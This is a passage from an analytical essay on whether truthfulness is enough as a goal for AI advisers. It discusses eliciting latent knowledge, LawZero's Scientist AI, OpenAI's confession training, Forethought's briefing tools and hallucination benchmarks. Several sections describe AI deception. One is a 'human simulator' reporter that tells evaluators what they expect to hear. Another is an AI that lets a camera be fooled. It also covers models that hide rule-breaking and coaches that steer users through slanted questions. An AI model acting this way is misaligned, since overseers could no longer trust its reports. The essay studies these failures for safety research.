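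The minister can make the question more definite by stating what they would know when looking back, as in "What would I regret once we know how many children fell ill?" The answer depends on events, and an adviser can forecast it. But by choosing that condition, the minister has already decided that the number of illnesses matters more than who suffers them. The adviser could instead report that the answer changes depending on which of the two the minister reflects on, which would be true and probably more useful.

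This difficulty matters most when the adviser has to rank conflicting aims. It hardly affects the original vaccine purchase, because the ministry would be unhappy about wasted doses under any sensible way of thinking about them. The question about descriptions usually has a definite answer too, although the adviser may know only how people in general respond, not how this patient would.

### When the system does not know

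An adviser that never connected the vaccines with the clinics' refrigerators would reply, "I know of nothing else that would change your choice." This would be true, and the adviser could add a well-calibrated estimate of the chance that it had missed something. But the answer would not help the ministry, which still would not know what to check.

The same problem affects the whole list. An adviser can't suggest a better question if it can't think of one, or rank risks it doesn't know about. If nobody has thought of a possibility, a follow-up question won't reveal it.

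An answer can also do harm by naming a lesser worry. If the adviser knows of no storage problem, it may truthfully say that the worst risk it knows of is a late lorry, and the ministry may conclude that there is nothing worse. Zheng and colleagues found that people accepted more errors on topics an assistant had asked them about. This suggests that such reassurance is a real danger, although the participants were answering questions, not asking them as the ministry is.

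However, asking a system what it left out can prompt it to reason further as well as report. If it already has the relevant facts but hasn't connected them, the question can lead it to find something it had missed.

OpenAI has tried a related kind of questioning on its own models. In *How confessions can keep language models honest*, it describes training a model to produce a second output, called a confession, that is separate from the main answer and rewarded only for honesty. The model therefore earns a reward instead of a penalty for admitting that it broke an instruction. In *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, the researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to list every instruction and goal that its answer should have met, how well it had met each one, and anything it was unsure about. Leaving an item out counted against the confession.

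OpenAI found that models were less likely to confess honestly when they had broken an instruction out of confusion than when they had done so intentionally. This fits the distinction between withholding something and not noticing it, since a model that misunderstood an instruction may not know it has anything to confess. The evidence is indirect because confessions cover whether a model followed its instructions, not what it overlooked about the world.

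### Taking the answer in

A true and relevant answer is wasted if the person can't understand it or won't act on it. The minister with a few minutes to spare may not read four extra answers, and a leader may not understand an answer about one of Wei Dai's illegible problems.

Conversation helps with some of this because, unlike with a written briefing, a minister who doesn't follow an answer can ask for a shorter one, an example, or the name of an expert who would disagree. If the minister understands the answer but refuses to act on it, the guidance is not at fault, and an adviser that volunteered the same point would do no better.

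### Getting a system to report what it knows

The reply also assumes that developers can make a system report what it knows. How to do so is an open research problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out the problem. *Latent* knowledge is information that a system uses internally but does not show in its output.

The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to operate. An AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI carries out a sequence that should get a good rating. Some sequences would let the diamond disappear while the camera kept showing it. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out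 that something would interfere with the camera, a decisive fact that the people judging the video don't have.

The obvious remedy is to train an extra part of the system, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers for simple cases that they fully understand, and hope that the reporter will also answer honestly in harder ones. But two very different reporters would pass this training:

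- A *direct translator* converts the AI's own understanding of the situation into human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

A reporter that translates the AI's model of the world and one that simulates human judgement agree whenever people would judge the situation correctly. They differ when something fools people, and nobody can supply reliable training answers for those cases. If the training answers contain human mistakes, training will favour the human simulator because it reproduces them. Rewarding simpler reporters does not reliably help, because imitating a person's reasoning may be simpler than translating a very detailed model of the world.

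A human simulator would undermine the standing list. If asked what the ministry would most regret not having been told, it would name whatever a human evaluator expected to hear. The answer would sound perceptive, but it would omit exactly the points the evaluator had missed.

The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. The problem still has no general solution.

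### Why narrow questions might be enough

Christiano and colleagues do not ask for answers to everything. They aim for *narrow* elicitation, which covers questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer. "Is the diamond there?" qualifies, while "Is this a good future?" does not. They think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough to use powerful AI safely, for roughly these reasons:

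1. With honest answers to narrow questions, people can tell whether a plan would keep them safe, fed and free to think over the next day.
2. They can also judge which of their possible future selves they would trust to take the next decision.
3. That future self can choose another in the same way, and so on through a long series.
4. The later selves will have had time to understand considerations that nobody grasps today, so people today can leave the hardest questions to them.

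If this is right, AI systems have to protect the conditions in which people can discover crucial considerations, but don't have to discover every one themselves. This approach also avoids much of the trouble with indefinite answers, because it postpones the questions that have no definite answer.

Christiano and colleagues say the plan requires that keeping people safe be fairly easy, and that it be acceptable for AI systems to do little more than the basics while people work out what they want. The plan suits decisions about the distant future better than most of the decisions in this argument. The ministry has to buy vaccines before the rains, and if the doses spoil, a wiser minister ten years later cannot recover them. A government could still use the idea by preferring choices it can reverse.

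Christiano and colleagues give an example close to the case of London's sanitary reformers. They imagine an AI that knows viruses cause flu, while the people questioning it blame *miasma*, or bad air. Narrow elicitation does not require the AI to explain viruses. If a virus makes ten guests ill after a party, they would want the AI to answer that miasma was present, because that is the closest match in the questioners' terms. If a poisoner had caused the illness, they would want it to answer that miasma was not to blame.

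An adviser of this kind could know how cholera spreads and never mention it. But the reformers could have asked, "Will more people die of cholera if we flush the sewers into the Thames?" without having the concept of waterborne disease. The question is narrow, and a truthful adviser that knew the answer would have said yes. People who lack a concept can often learn what they need by asking about results they already understand. The method fails only if the adviser lacks the concept too, as any adviser in the 1840s probably would have.

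Narrow questions are much worse at detecting subtle influence. Christiano and colleagues describe a person who watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer and, five years later, decides to devote their life to making paperclips. The person looks back and sees nothing wrong. Answers to narrow questions would not reveal the manipulation, because they do not distinguish random influences from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand.

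Their tentative solution is to compare many possible futures that would have looked equally good in advance. Almost all versions of the person think a life of paperclips is a bad idea, and only the one who saw that advertisement disagrees, so the AI should discount that version's opinion. An adviser could similarly report what most of the minister's possible future selves would regret.

Christiano and colleagues also give a case where this majority rule goes wrong. In their example, people slowly lose their reason in every mixture of air except the normal one. Most possible versions of a person would then be irrational, and the rule would discount the sane one. To use the rule well, an adviser would have to know which conditions help people think well, and that is part of what the minister wanted advice about.

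### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes to remove a system's reasons for hiding things. Its *Scientist AI* would explain the world and estimate probabilities without having goals of its own. Users could question any part of an explanation and get gradually more detail, as scientists do when they review one another's work. The lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is a pioneer of deep learning and scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit that develops the proposal.

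LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the central component, the Predictor. A user enters a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and the Predictor returns a probability, such as 0.05. Two features of its training are meant to keep the answers honest:

- *Contextualisation* separates facts from claims. If a website states that the Earth is flat, the training data records that the website made the claim, and the Predictor has to estimate whether it is true.
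- *Consequence invariance* means that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. It therefore has no incentive to flatter users or push them towards a particular choice.

Such a system would suit the reply, since it would be calibrated and would gain nothing by misleading anyone, but it would not volunteer anything. Someone has to write the statement "These vaccines will spoil in the clinics" before the Predictor can assign it a probability of 95 per cent. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, acknowledge that a component that only estimates probabilities cannot form hypotheses or "come up with insightful questions". They therefore add a *generator*, which proposes hypotheses and arguments for the estimator to check. The design can tolerate an unreliable or even misleading generator, provided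 the estimator is neutral.

The generator may still miss things. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, which shows the height of the spot where one is standing. The searcher can't be sure of finding every mountain without visiting every spot. They suggest giving the system all existing human theories as hypotheses, so that it would not miss an explanation somebody had already proposed. That would help with a fact in the technical literature that a ministry had overlooked, but not with a consideration nobody had thought of.

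They also want the system to suggest experiments likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. The new evidence would reveal some of what was missed. But someone would still have to direct the experiments towards what the ministry needed to know.

### What LawZero's safety case covers

In July 2026 LawZero published a formal argument for the design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. In it, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use "honest" to mean calibrated, fair and non-strategic, and they stress that an honest Predictor can be wrong. This differs from defining honesty as asserting only what one believes, because it also restricts how the system arrives at its answers.

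Their central result limits the chance that training will produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one likely to cause a specified serious harm despite the safeguards:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

They first group possible Predictors by how closely each fits the training target. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. They expect *R* to be tiny because causing serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and *C* to be small because training never rewards the effects of an answer. They argue for both assumptions but have not measured either in a working system.

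The result covers a Predictor that systematically underestimates harm, which is close to a failure to disclose, but not honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Bengio and colleagues also leave open whether the training data contain enough information for the Predictor to recognise the relevant hazards. A Predictor that had never learned about the clinics' refrigerators could meet every condition of the theorem and still fail to identify the problem with the purchase.

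They also claim only a partial solution to ARC's problem. Their system has to state the explanations it relies on in ordinary language, which should make hidden reasoning easier to find. But it might also hold information it cannot put into words, which questioning would not reveal.

Two details of the design would complicate the standing list. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so a user asking whether its last answer was misleading would have to include that answer in the question. The wider system also returns "noprediction" when it estimates that releasing an answer would add too much risk of harm. This is sensible for a question about making a toxin, but it means users could not treat every refusal as a sign of deception, as Evans and colleagues hoped they could.

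Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a safe public version might also have to reject questions about how agents, such as people, would behave. Taken literally, that would rule out the most useful questions, such as whether a third party would call an answer misleading or what the user would later regret. The restriction is meant to stop people from extracting dangerous advice by asking what an expert would do, so a narrower filter might be enough.

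Questions about regret can involve what Bengio and colleagues call *performative prediction*, in which a forecast changes what it describes. Suppose the minister will probably regret the town plan if the adviser predicts regret, and probably won't if it predicts none. Either forecast would then probably come true. Bengio and colleagues would have separate software choose between such forecasts by openly stated criteria, which makes the choice easier to inspect, but somebody still has to decide which forecast the minister should hear.

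The design is still under development. LawZero (2026) announced in late July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the design's core components at scale.

### Systems that volunteer help

Forethought's design sketches start from the opposite end, with systems that offer considerations and questions before anyone asks. A *deep briefing* system would work in three stages:

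1. It has a short conversation about the decision and reads the user's emails and other documents.
2. It looks for precedents, works out who has a stake in the decision, generates options, and searches for their weak points. If important information is missing, it finds the information or includes finding it among the options.
3. It writes a short brief that marks how confident it is about each point. The user can expand any section or see how the analysis changes under different assumptions.

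If such a system had read the province's equipment records, it might well have found the problem with the refrigerators. But much of that advantage comes from gathering evidence. A truthful adviser with the same records and analytical ability could have found the problem when the ministry asked what it might regret. The distinctive benefit of deep briefing is that it does not rely on the ministry to ask that question.

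Forethought expects two main difficulties. Much of what matters in a real decision is hard to put into words or find in documents, and current models do worse when good advice depends heavily on the details of an unusual situation. Both difficulties would equally limit a system that answered only when asked.

*Reflection scaffolding* is further from truthfulness amplification, because it consists largely of asking the user questions. Forethought imagines an AI coach that lets the person do most of the talking, notices emotions, pushes back where something seems wrong, and helps them separate what they want from what they think they should want. It could then suggest small experiments and check later how they went. If the minister used such a coach to choose between the villages and the towns, it would help the minister think until a view emerged, without having to predict what the minister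 would regret.

Truthfulness does little to constrain such a coach. If it asks how the minister would explain the town plan to a village mother, and never mentions the 3,000 other children, it will push the minister towards the villages without saying anything false. The minister could guard against this by asking a separate truthful system which questions a supporter of the town plan would have asked.

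People also have to be willing to use these tools. Forethought warns that those who would gain most from reflection may be the least likely to try it, and mentions decision-makers in governments and AI laboratories as an important case. The standing list has the same weakness, since a minister who is sure of a decision has little reason to ask what is wrong with it. A third sketch describes a *guardian angel* that would step in unasked when a user seemed about to do something they would regret, but Forethought thinks it would have to be very reliable before people tolerated the interruptions.

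The two approaches differ most over what developers should learn from results. Forethought suggests judging these tools by what users think after careful reflection, rather than by their immediate reactions. LawZero's design keeps all such feedback out of the Predictor's training, because a system rewarded for the effects of its answers might learn to steer people. Christiano and colleagues similarly worry that it may be easier for an AI to make people's future selves satisfied than to serve them well. They suggest having people from one possible future evaluate another, so that the AI gains nothing by manipulating the people it affects.

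The ministry could also use both kinds of system. A briefing system would propose considerations, and a calibrated predictor with no stake in the purchase would estimate whether each was true and how many doses depended on it. The predictor could expose invented or exaggerated risks, which makes it safer to let the briefing system search widely. But if the briefing system never mentioned refrigerators, the predictor would have nothing about them to assess.

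## The case for keeping truthfulness as the target

A defender of truthfulness can admit that it leaves gaps that questioning can't close, because a target can be incomplete and still be the best one for training. The best target is the one that does the most good when developers train systems to meet it, which depends on how well they can measure success as well as on how much the target covers. In an invented example, false and overconfident statements cause 60 per cent of the harm from bad AI advice, and tests catch 80 per cent of them. Training against those tests could remove up to 48 per cent of the harm. "Good guidance" covers all of the harm by definition, but if tests of guidance catch only 40 per cent of failures, training against them removes 40 per cent at most. Guidance would be the better target in this example if its tests caught half of the failures.

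### Reasoning that people can check

*Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, an entry in AI Impacts' competition on wisdom that the judge David Manley recommended, opposes the competition's goal. It defines wisdom as "the ability to intuitively form good views about important topics". Intuitions are hard to justify, so other people have to take them on faith. The author thinks people should not do this with early versions of artificial general intelligence, whose intuitions might be better than ours but not by enough to justify blind trust, and whose aims might differ from ours. The author therefore thinks developers should build systems that reason in steps a person can check and truthfully report their internal picture of the problem in ordinary language. People would continue to make the overall moral judgements.

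The essay contrasts two imaginary advisers. A "Peter Singer AI", named after the moral philosopher, would start from moral intuitions that most people share and work out their implications, showing each step. A "Dalai Lama AI" would offer many insights that nobody could trace or verify. The author prefers the first for now, but accepts that people might eventually let an all-wise system decide without explaining itself, once they were very confident in it.

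Much of this depends on how wisdom is defined. The competition's definition was about avoiding large-scale errors. The author rejects it as too close to ordinary good reasoning, because it suggests generals and logistics experts who work methodically towards an objective. But a Peter Singer AI whose methodical reasoning avoided large errors would be wise by that definition, so the essay gives no reason to avoid wisdom in the competition's sense. The author partly concedes this by admitting to "arguably" shifting the goalposts.

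The narrower claim that people should be able to check a system's reasons before they act on its advice holds under either definition. But checkable reasons can still be incomplete. The vaccine adviser's comparison of efficacy, price and delivery was easy to follow, and every step was sound, but it left out storage. Someone who knew the clinics might have noticed the omission, which they could not have done from the recommendation alone, though nothing in the comparison would have prompted them to look for it.

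The essay's main example, AlphaGo, helps to explain the difficulty. This Go-playing program combined a network that quickly picked out promising moves with a search that worked through their consequences. The author compares the network to wisdom and the search to careful reasoning, and notes that the search would be hopeless alone because there are too many possible games. The quality of the reasoning therefore depended on which moves the program considered. If AI systems do the careful reasoning and people supply all the intuition, the ministry will still draw up the shortlist of vaccines, which was the original problem.

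The defender can repair the argument by distinguishing suggestions from recommendations. An adviser that asks "Have you checked how the clinics store vaccines?" doesn't have to explain where the idea came from, because the ministry can phone a clinic and find out, but one that says "Buy the third product" should give reasons. AI systems could then use intuition freely to propose options, as long as their recommendations rest on reasons that people can check. LawZero's Scientist AI divides the work in a similar way.

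Checking a system's reasons is useful only if they are the ones it actually used. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that the reasoning a model writes out may be a plausible explanation for an answer it would have given anyway. An adviser's claims about the world don't have this weakness, because the ministry can check a predicted delivery date against the actual one, however the adviser arrived at it.

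### Errors of fact

The second argument is that accurate beliefs would prevent most disasters. The clearest example is Finnveden's estimate that reasonable and well-calibrated beliefs about AI takeover would more than halve the risk of takeover. But a truthful adviser changes people's beliefs only if someone asks about the risk and trusts the answer.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the risk of takeover is 10 per cent, and would be 4 per cent if leaders had calibrated beliefs, after allowing for those who would know the danger and still do nothing. Suppose also that there is a 50 per cent chance that they ask their advisers about it, and a 60 per cent chance that they believe what they hear. Treating all the leaders as one, the expected risk is

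10 − 0.5 × 0.6 × (10 − 4) = 8.2 per cent

If the advisers always gave the warning without being asked, the risk would fall to 6.4 per cent, doubling the benefit. Leaders might take a warning less seriously if they hadn't asked for it. But even if they had only a 40 per cent chance of believing it, the risk would be 7.6 per cent, still lower than if the advisers waited to be asked.

In the Forethought article, Finnveden argues that people often choose to learn the truth when the choice is clear to them, but that people with poor methods can't easily tell which new methods are better. He also thinks people may welcome a powerful forecasting method while they expect it to confirm their beliefs, then oppose it once they know it won't. This is a reason to build trustworthy advisers early, before they produce unwelcome conclusions.

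Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, goes further and describes how true advice might lead to action. The danger in question is an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems and progress speeds up dramatically. Goldhaber argues that AI advisers would warn against one if, and only if, it really was dangerous, and that humanity could then coordinate a response. This depends on three conditions:

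- People trust AI systems and turn to them for advice.
- The systems deserve that trust, because they consistently use reliable methods to find out what is true and avoid deceiving themselves.
- The systems share enough common ground that different advisers, and different people, can trust one another's reasoning.

The last condition matters because few companies or governments want to stop alone. In one of Goldhaber's scenarios, nearly everyone in the world has a trusted adviser, learns of the danger, and realises that everyone else has learned of it too. Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to pause or race, and the payoffs to one of them are as follows:

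| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If the rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1, so pausing is better only if *p* is above one half. Even a company that knows a race is dangerous therefore does better by pausing only if it thinks its rival will probably pause too. Advisers who give everyone the same trusted warning could create that expectation.

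The argument fails if the payoffs are slightly different. If racing while the rival pauses were worth 4 instead of 2, racing would be worth 3*p* + 1, which is always more than 3*p*. Two perfectly informed companies would then race, although both would prefer that neither did. They would need an enforceable agreement that changed the payoffs. Goldhaber does expect advisers to suggest hardware and institutions that would let rivals verify each other's behaviour, but proposing a better option goes beyond answering questions truthfully.

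Goldhaber's advisers go beyond truthfulness in other ways. They highlight the danger to members of the public, many of whom may never have asked about it. They also have what Goldhaber calls a "fiduciary attitude", meaning they serve the interests a user would endorse on reflection, even if the user would rather be flattered. The argument therefore supports good guidance at least as much as it supports truthfulness. Goldhaber also assumes that the advisers give good answers, and lists the difficulty of validating those answers as a reason for doubt.

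Most large errors may still be errors of fact. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the planners of the Castle Bravo test made such an error when they calculated the fallout from the wrong part of the cloud. But if errors of fact cause most disasters, developers need systems that discover more facts as well as systems that report them truthfully.

### How often leading models guess

Current systems are still far from truthful on hard factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on subjects such as law, health and software engineering, and measures how often they guess when they do not know. The firm, which evaluates AI models independently, calls this the hallucination rate:

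hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is calculated only from the questions a model did not answer correctly. A rate of 50 per cent means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions and a partial answer or none to the rest, not that half of all its answers were wrong. The most recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

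| Model | Developer | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | Google | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum effort) | OpenAI | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum effort) | OpenAI | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |

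Newer models sometimes guess more than older ones. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often than GPT-6 Astra, and Carbon more often than Argon, though the share of questions Carbon gets right is also 10 percentage points higher.

The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is easier to interpret. Carbon answers 58 per cent of questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 11 per cent of the rest, or about 5 per cent of all questions. Opus 5.5 has a hallucination rate of 50 per cent and a net score of 48 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), which implies that it answers about 65 per cent correctly and 17 per cent wrongly. Opus 5.5 therefore gives more correct answers than Carbon, but also more than three times as many wrong ones. These figures don't describe everyday use, because the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

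Even so, truthfulness has probably improved. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version of the test, all but three models were more likely to answer a hard question wrongly than correctly. The firm blamed how other tests score models. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses none, a guess with probability *q* of being right earns *q* points on average, so guessing always scores better than not answering. If a wrong answer loses one point, the guess earns *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 on average, and a model should answer only when it is more likely than not to be right.

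A critic can reply that Argon's 4 per cent shows the problem is solvable, so developers who lag behind may need better incentives more than they need the field's main research effort. A low rate is also weak evidence of good guidance, since an adviser that never guessed could still leave out the refrigerators. Developers haven't solved omission either. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software, because it was more likely to omit key facts. Since models still make things up and leave things out, their hallucination rates can't show which problem deserves the next year of work.

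The defender's better argument is that developers may need to make progress on truthfulness before a more forthcoming adviser is worth having. An adviser that volunteers more has more chances to be wrong. On these hard questions, roughly one in five of the full answers from Opus 5.5 is wrong. If a briefing system were equally unreliable, about one in five of the considerations it raised would be false, and a busy minister would have to find out which. Questioning an adviser about what it left out also works only if its answers are true.

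### False claims and political capture

A company's claim that its AI adviser is wise is hard to disprove, whereas anyone who doubts that a system is truthful can look for a false statement and publish it. Even claims of truthfulness can be abused, and Goldhaber worries about "truth-washing", in which many groups claim to build truthful AI and outsiders can't tell which ones do. Goldhaber also points out that AI companies have a strong incentive to play down catastrophic risks. An adviser trained to be "wise" could do this by treating such risks as a distraction from practical matters, without saying anything false that a critic could quote.

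Companies can also revise figures about truthfulness, but outsiders can at least notice the change. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. The reported hallucination rate was 4.2 per cent shortly before OpenAI publicised the final version and 2 per cent about two hours after that. The figure for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. OpenAI described the changes as fixes that made the numbers its best estimate of the models' performance. Artificial Analysis later reported 50 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on its own test, so "hallucination rate" can refer to very different measurements. Outsiders would have had no number to compare if the announcement had said only that the model was wiser.

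However, Evans and colleagues recognised in "Truthful AI" that standards of truth can be captured too. A government could use the institutions that judge AI statements for propaganda or censorship. Those institutions could also come to treat the accepted view of the day as settled by accident. If London's sanitary reformers had run such an institution in the 1840s, they might have classed the claim that water carries cholera as a negligent falsehood.

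The narrow standard would make this kind of capture hard to notice because, once captured, it can cause omissions that it cannot detect. A system can always comply by staying silent, so London's AI advisers would have stopped mentioning water. Everything they still said could have been true, and a fact-checker would have found nothing wrong.

To reduce the danger, Evans and colleagues favour rules that target egregious falsehoods and leave room for reasonable disagreement. Finnveden similarly argues in the Forethought article that a law against blatant AI falsehoods might do good if judges applied it fairly and set a high threshold, but could be very harmful as a tool for political agendas. He would like institutions with different political affiliations to verify the same AI systems, or to each train their own truth-seeking system and see whether the systems reach similar conclusions.

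A standard of wisdom would also need judges, and they would have more discretion. Captured judges of wisdom could suppress an idea just by rewarding advisers for giving it less attention, whereas captured judges of truth would have to declare a particular true statement false, and critics could then test that statement. In this respect, truthfulness is the safer standard to enforce, at least on questions where people can gather evidence for themselves.

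But developers can pursue an aim that nobody enforces. Without any official definition of good advice, a company could train its models to mention what users would want to know, and rival evaluators could test the results in different ways. The danger of capture is a strong reason to keep legal standards narrow, but a weaker reason for developers to aim no higher than the law requires. A company might still define wisdom to suit its own interests.

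### Adding humility and truth-seeking

Marchal and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and Google Research, take a position between truthfulness alone and a general aim of wisdom. They write about *epistemic agents*, AI systems that pursue knowledge without sustained human input and affect what people know. They keep truthfulness in the narrow sense of avoiding false statements and add two virtues. One is intellectual humility, or honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, which broad truthfulness already includes. The other is a disposition to pursue accuracy and revise beliefs.

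Truth-seeking extends the target to what a system does before it answers. A truth-seeking system looks for evidence that its picture of the world is wrong and revises that picture if it finds some. Marchal and colleagues think current systems do not do this for its own sake. A model may check that a citation exists, for instance, because its training rewarded accurate citations. They suggest rewarding curiosity, verification and cross-referencing directly. Where several AI agents work together, developers could also penalise an agent that reaches its goal by misleading a person or another agent.

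They also want advice to be *falsifiable*, so that people can find out if it is wrong. On request, a system should explain what evidence and tools it used, how it vetted its sources, and how it weighed conflicting evidence. It should also state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. That last requirement could have saved the ministry's vaccines. The adviser could have said, "This recommendation holds only if the clinics have deep freezers." The ministry could have checked that, and would not have needed to ask a clever question to learn it. The adviser would still have had to think of freezers, which is more likely if it has looked for reasons its recommendation might fail.

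Evaluators could measure parts of this wider target. Marchal and colleagues suggest scoring whether a system notices false or hidden assumptions in a request and challenges them respectfully. Some tests already measure more than the truth of individual statements. Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes a Decision Index that rewards models for being correct and suitably confident. One part measures whether the models' probabilities stay consistent across versions of 120 questions that reorder the options, swap their labels or negate the question.

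It is harder to tell from an answer how thoroughly a system searched. A developer could hide the clinics' equipment records among several hundred documents, then see whether the adviser finds them and changes its recommendation. That would test truth-seeking quite directly, but only for facts the developer already knew.

A truth-seeking system must also decide which truths to seek and when to stop. Marchal and colleagues want it to follow people's goals for knowledge and understanding, and acknowledge that these goals conflict. Someone may want a quick answer today and a deeper understanding in the long run, and a system that always gives quick answers may get in the way of that understanding. Groups also disagree about free speech, and standards of evidence and authority vary between cultures. Marchal and colleagues propose that people who can't agree on goals at least agree on procedures.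 The systems that produce and organise knowledge should be transparent, accountable and open to revision, and no single organisation should own them. This would also make political capture harder.

People can still disagree about what an adviser should volunteer. Marchal and colleagues discuss a user who wants to explore flat-Earth theory. A full and non-judgemental account would satisfy the user's curiosity, but it might also make the theory look more respectable. They suggest that the system add social considerations as context by default and leave the user in control. Somebody has to choose that context, though, and the user may find it irrelevant or pedantic.

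Fuller explanations can also backfire. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which people either ignored complex explanations or relied more heavily on the system just because it had provided one. A minister who sees a long audit trail beneath a recommendation may read none of it and still feel more confident. Marchal and colleagues suggest interactive explanations, which would let the minister start with the conclusion and open the evidence behind any claim that seemed doubtful.
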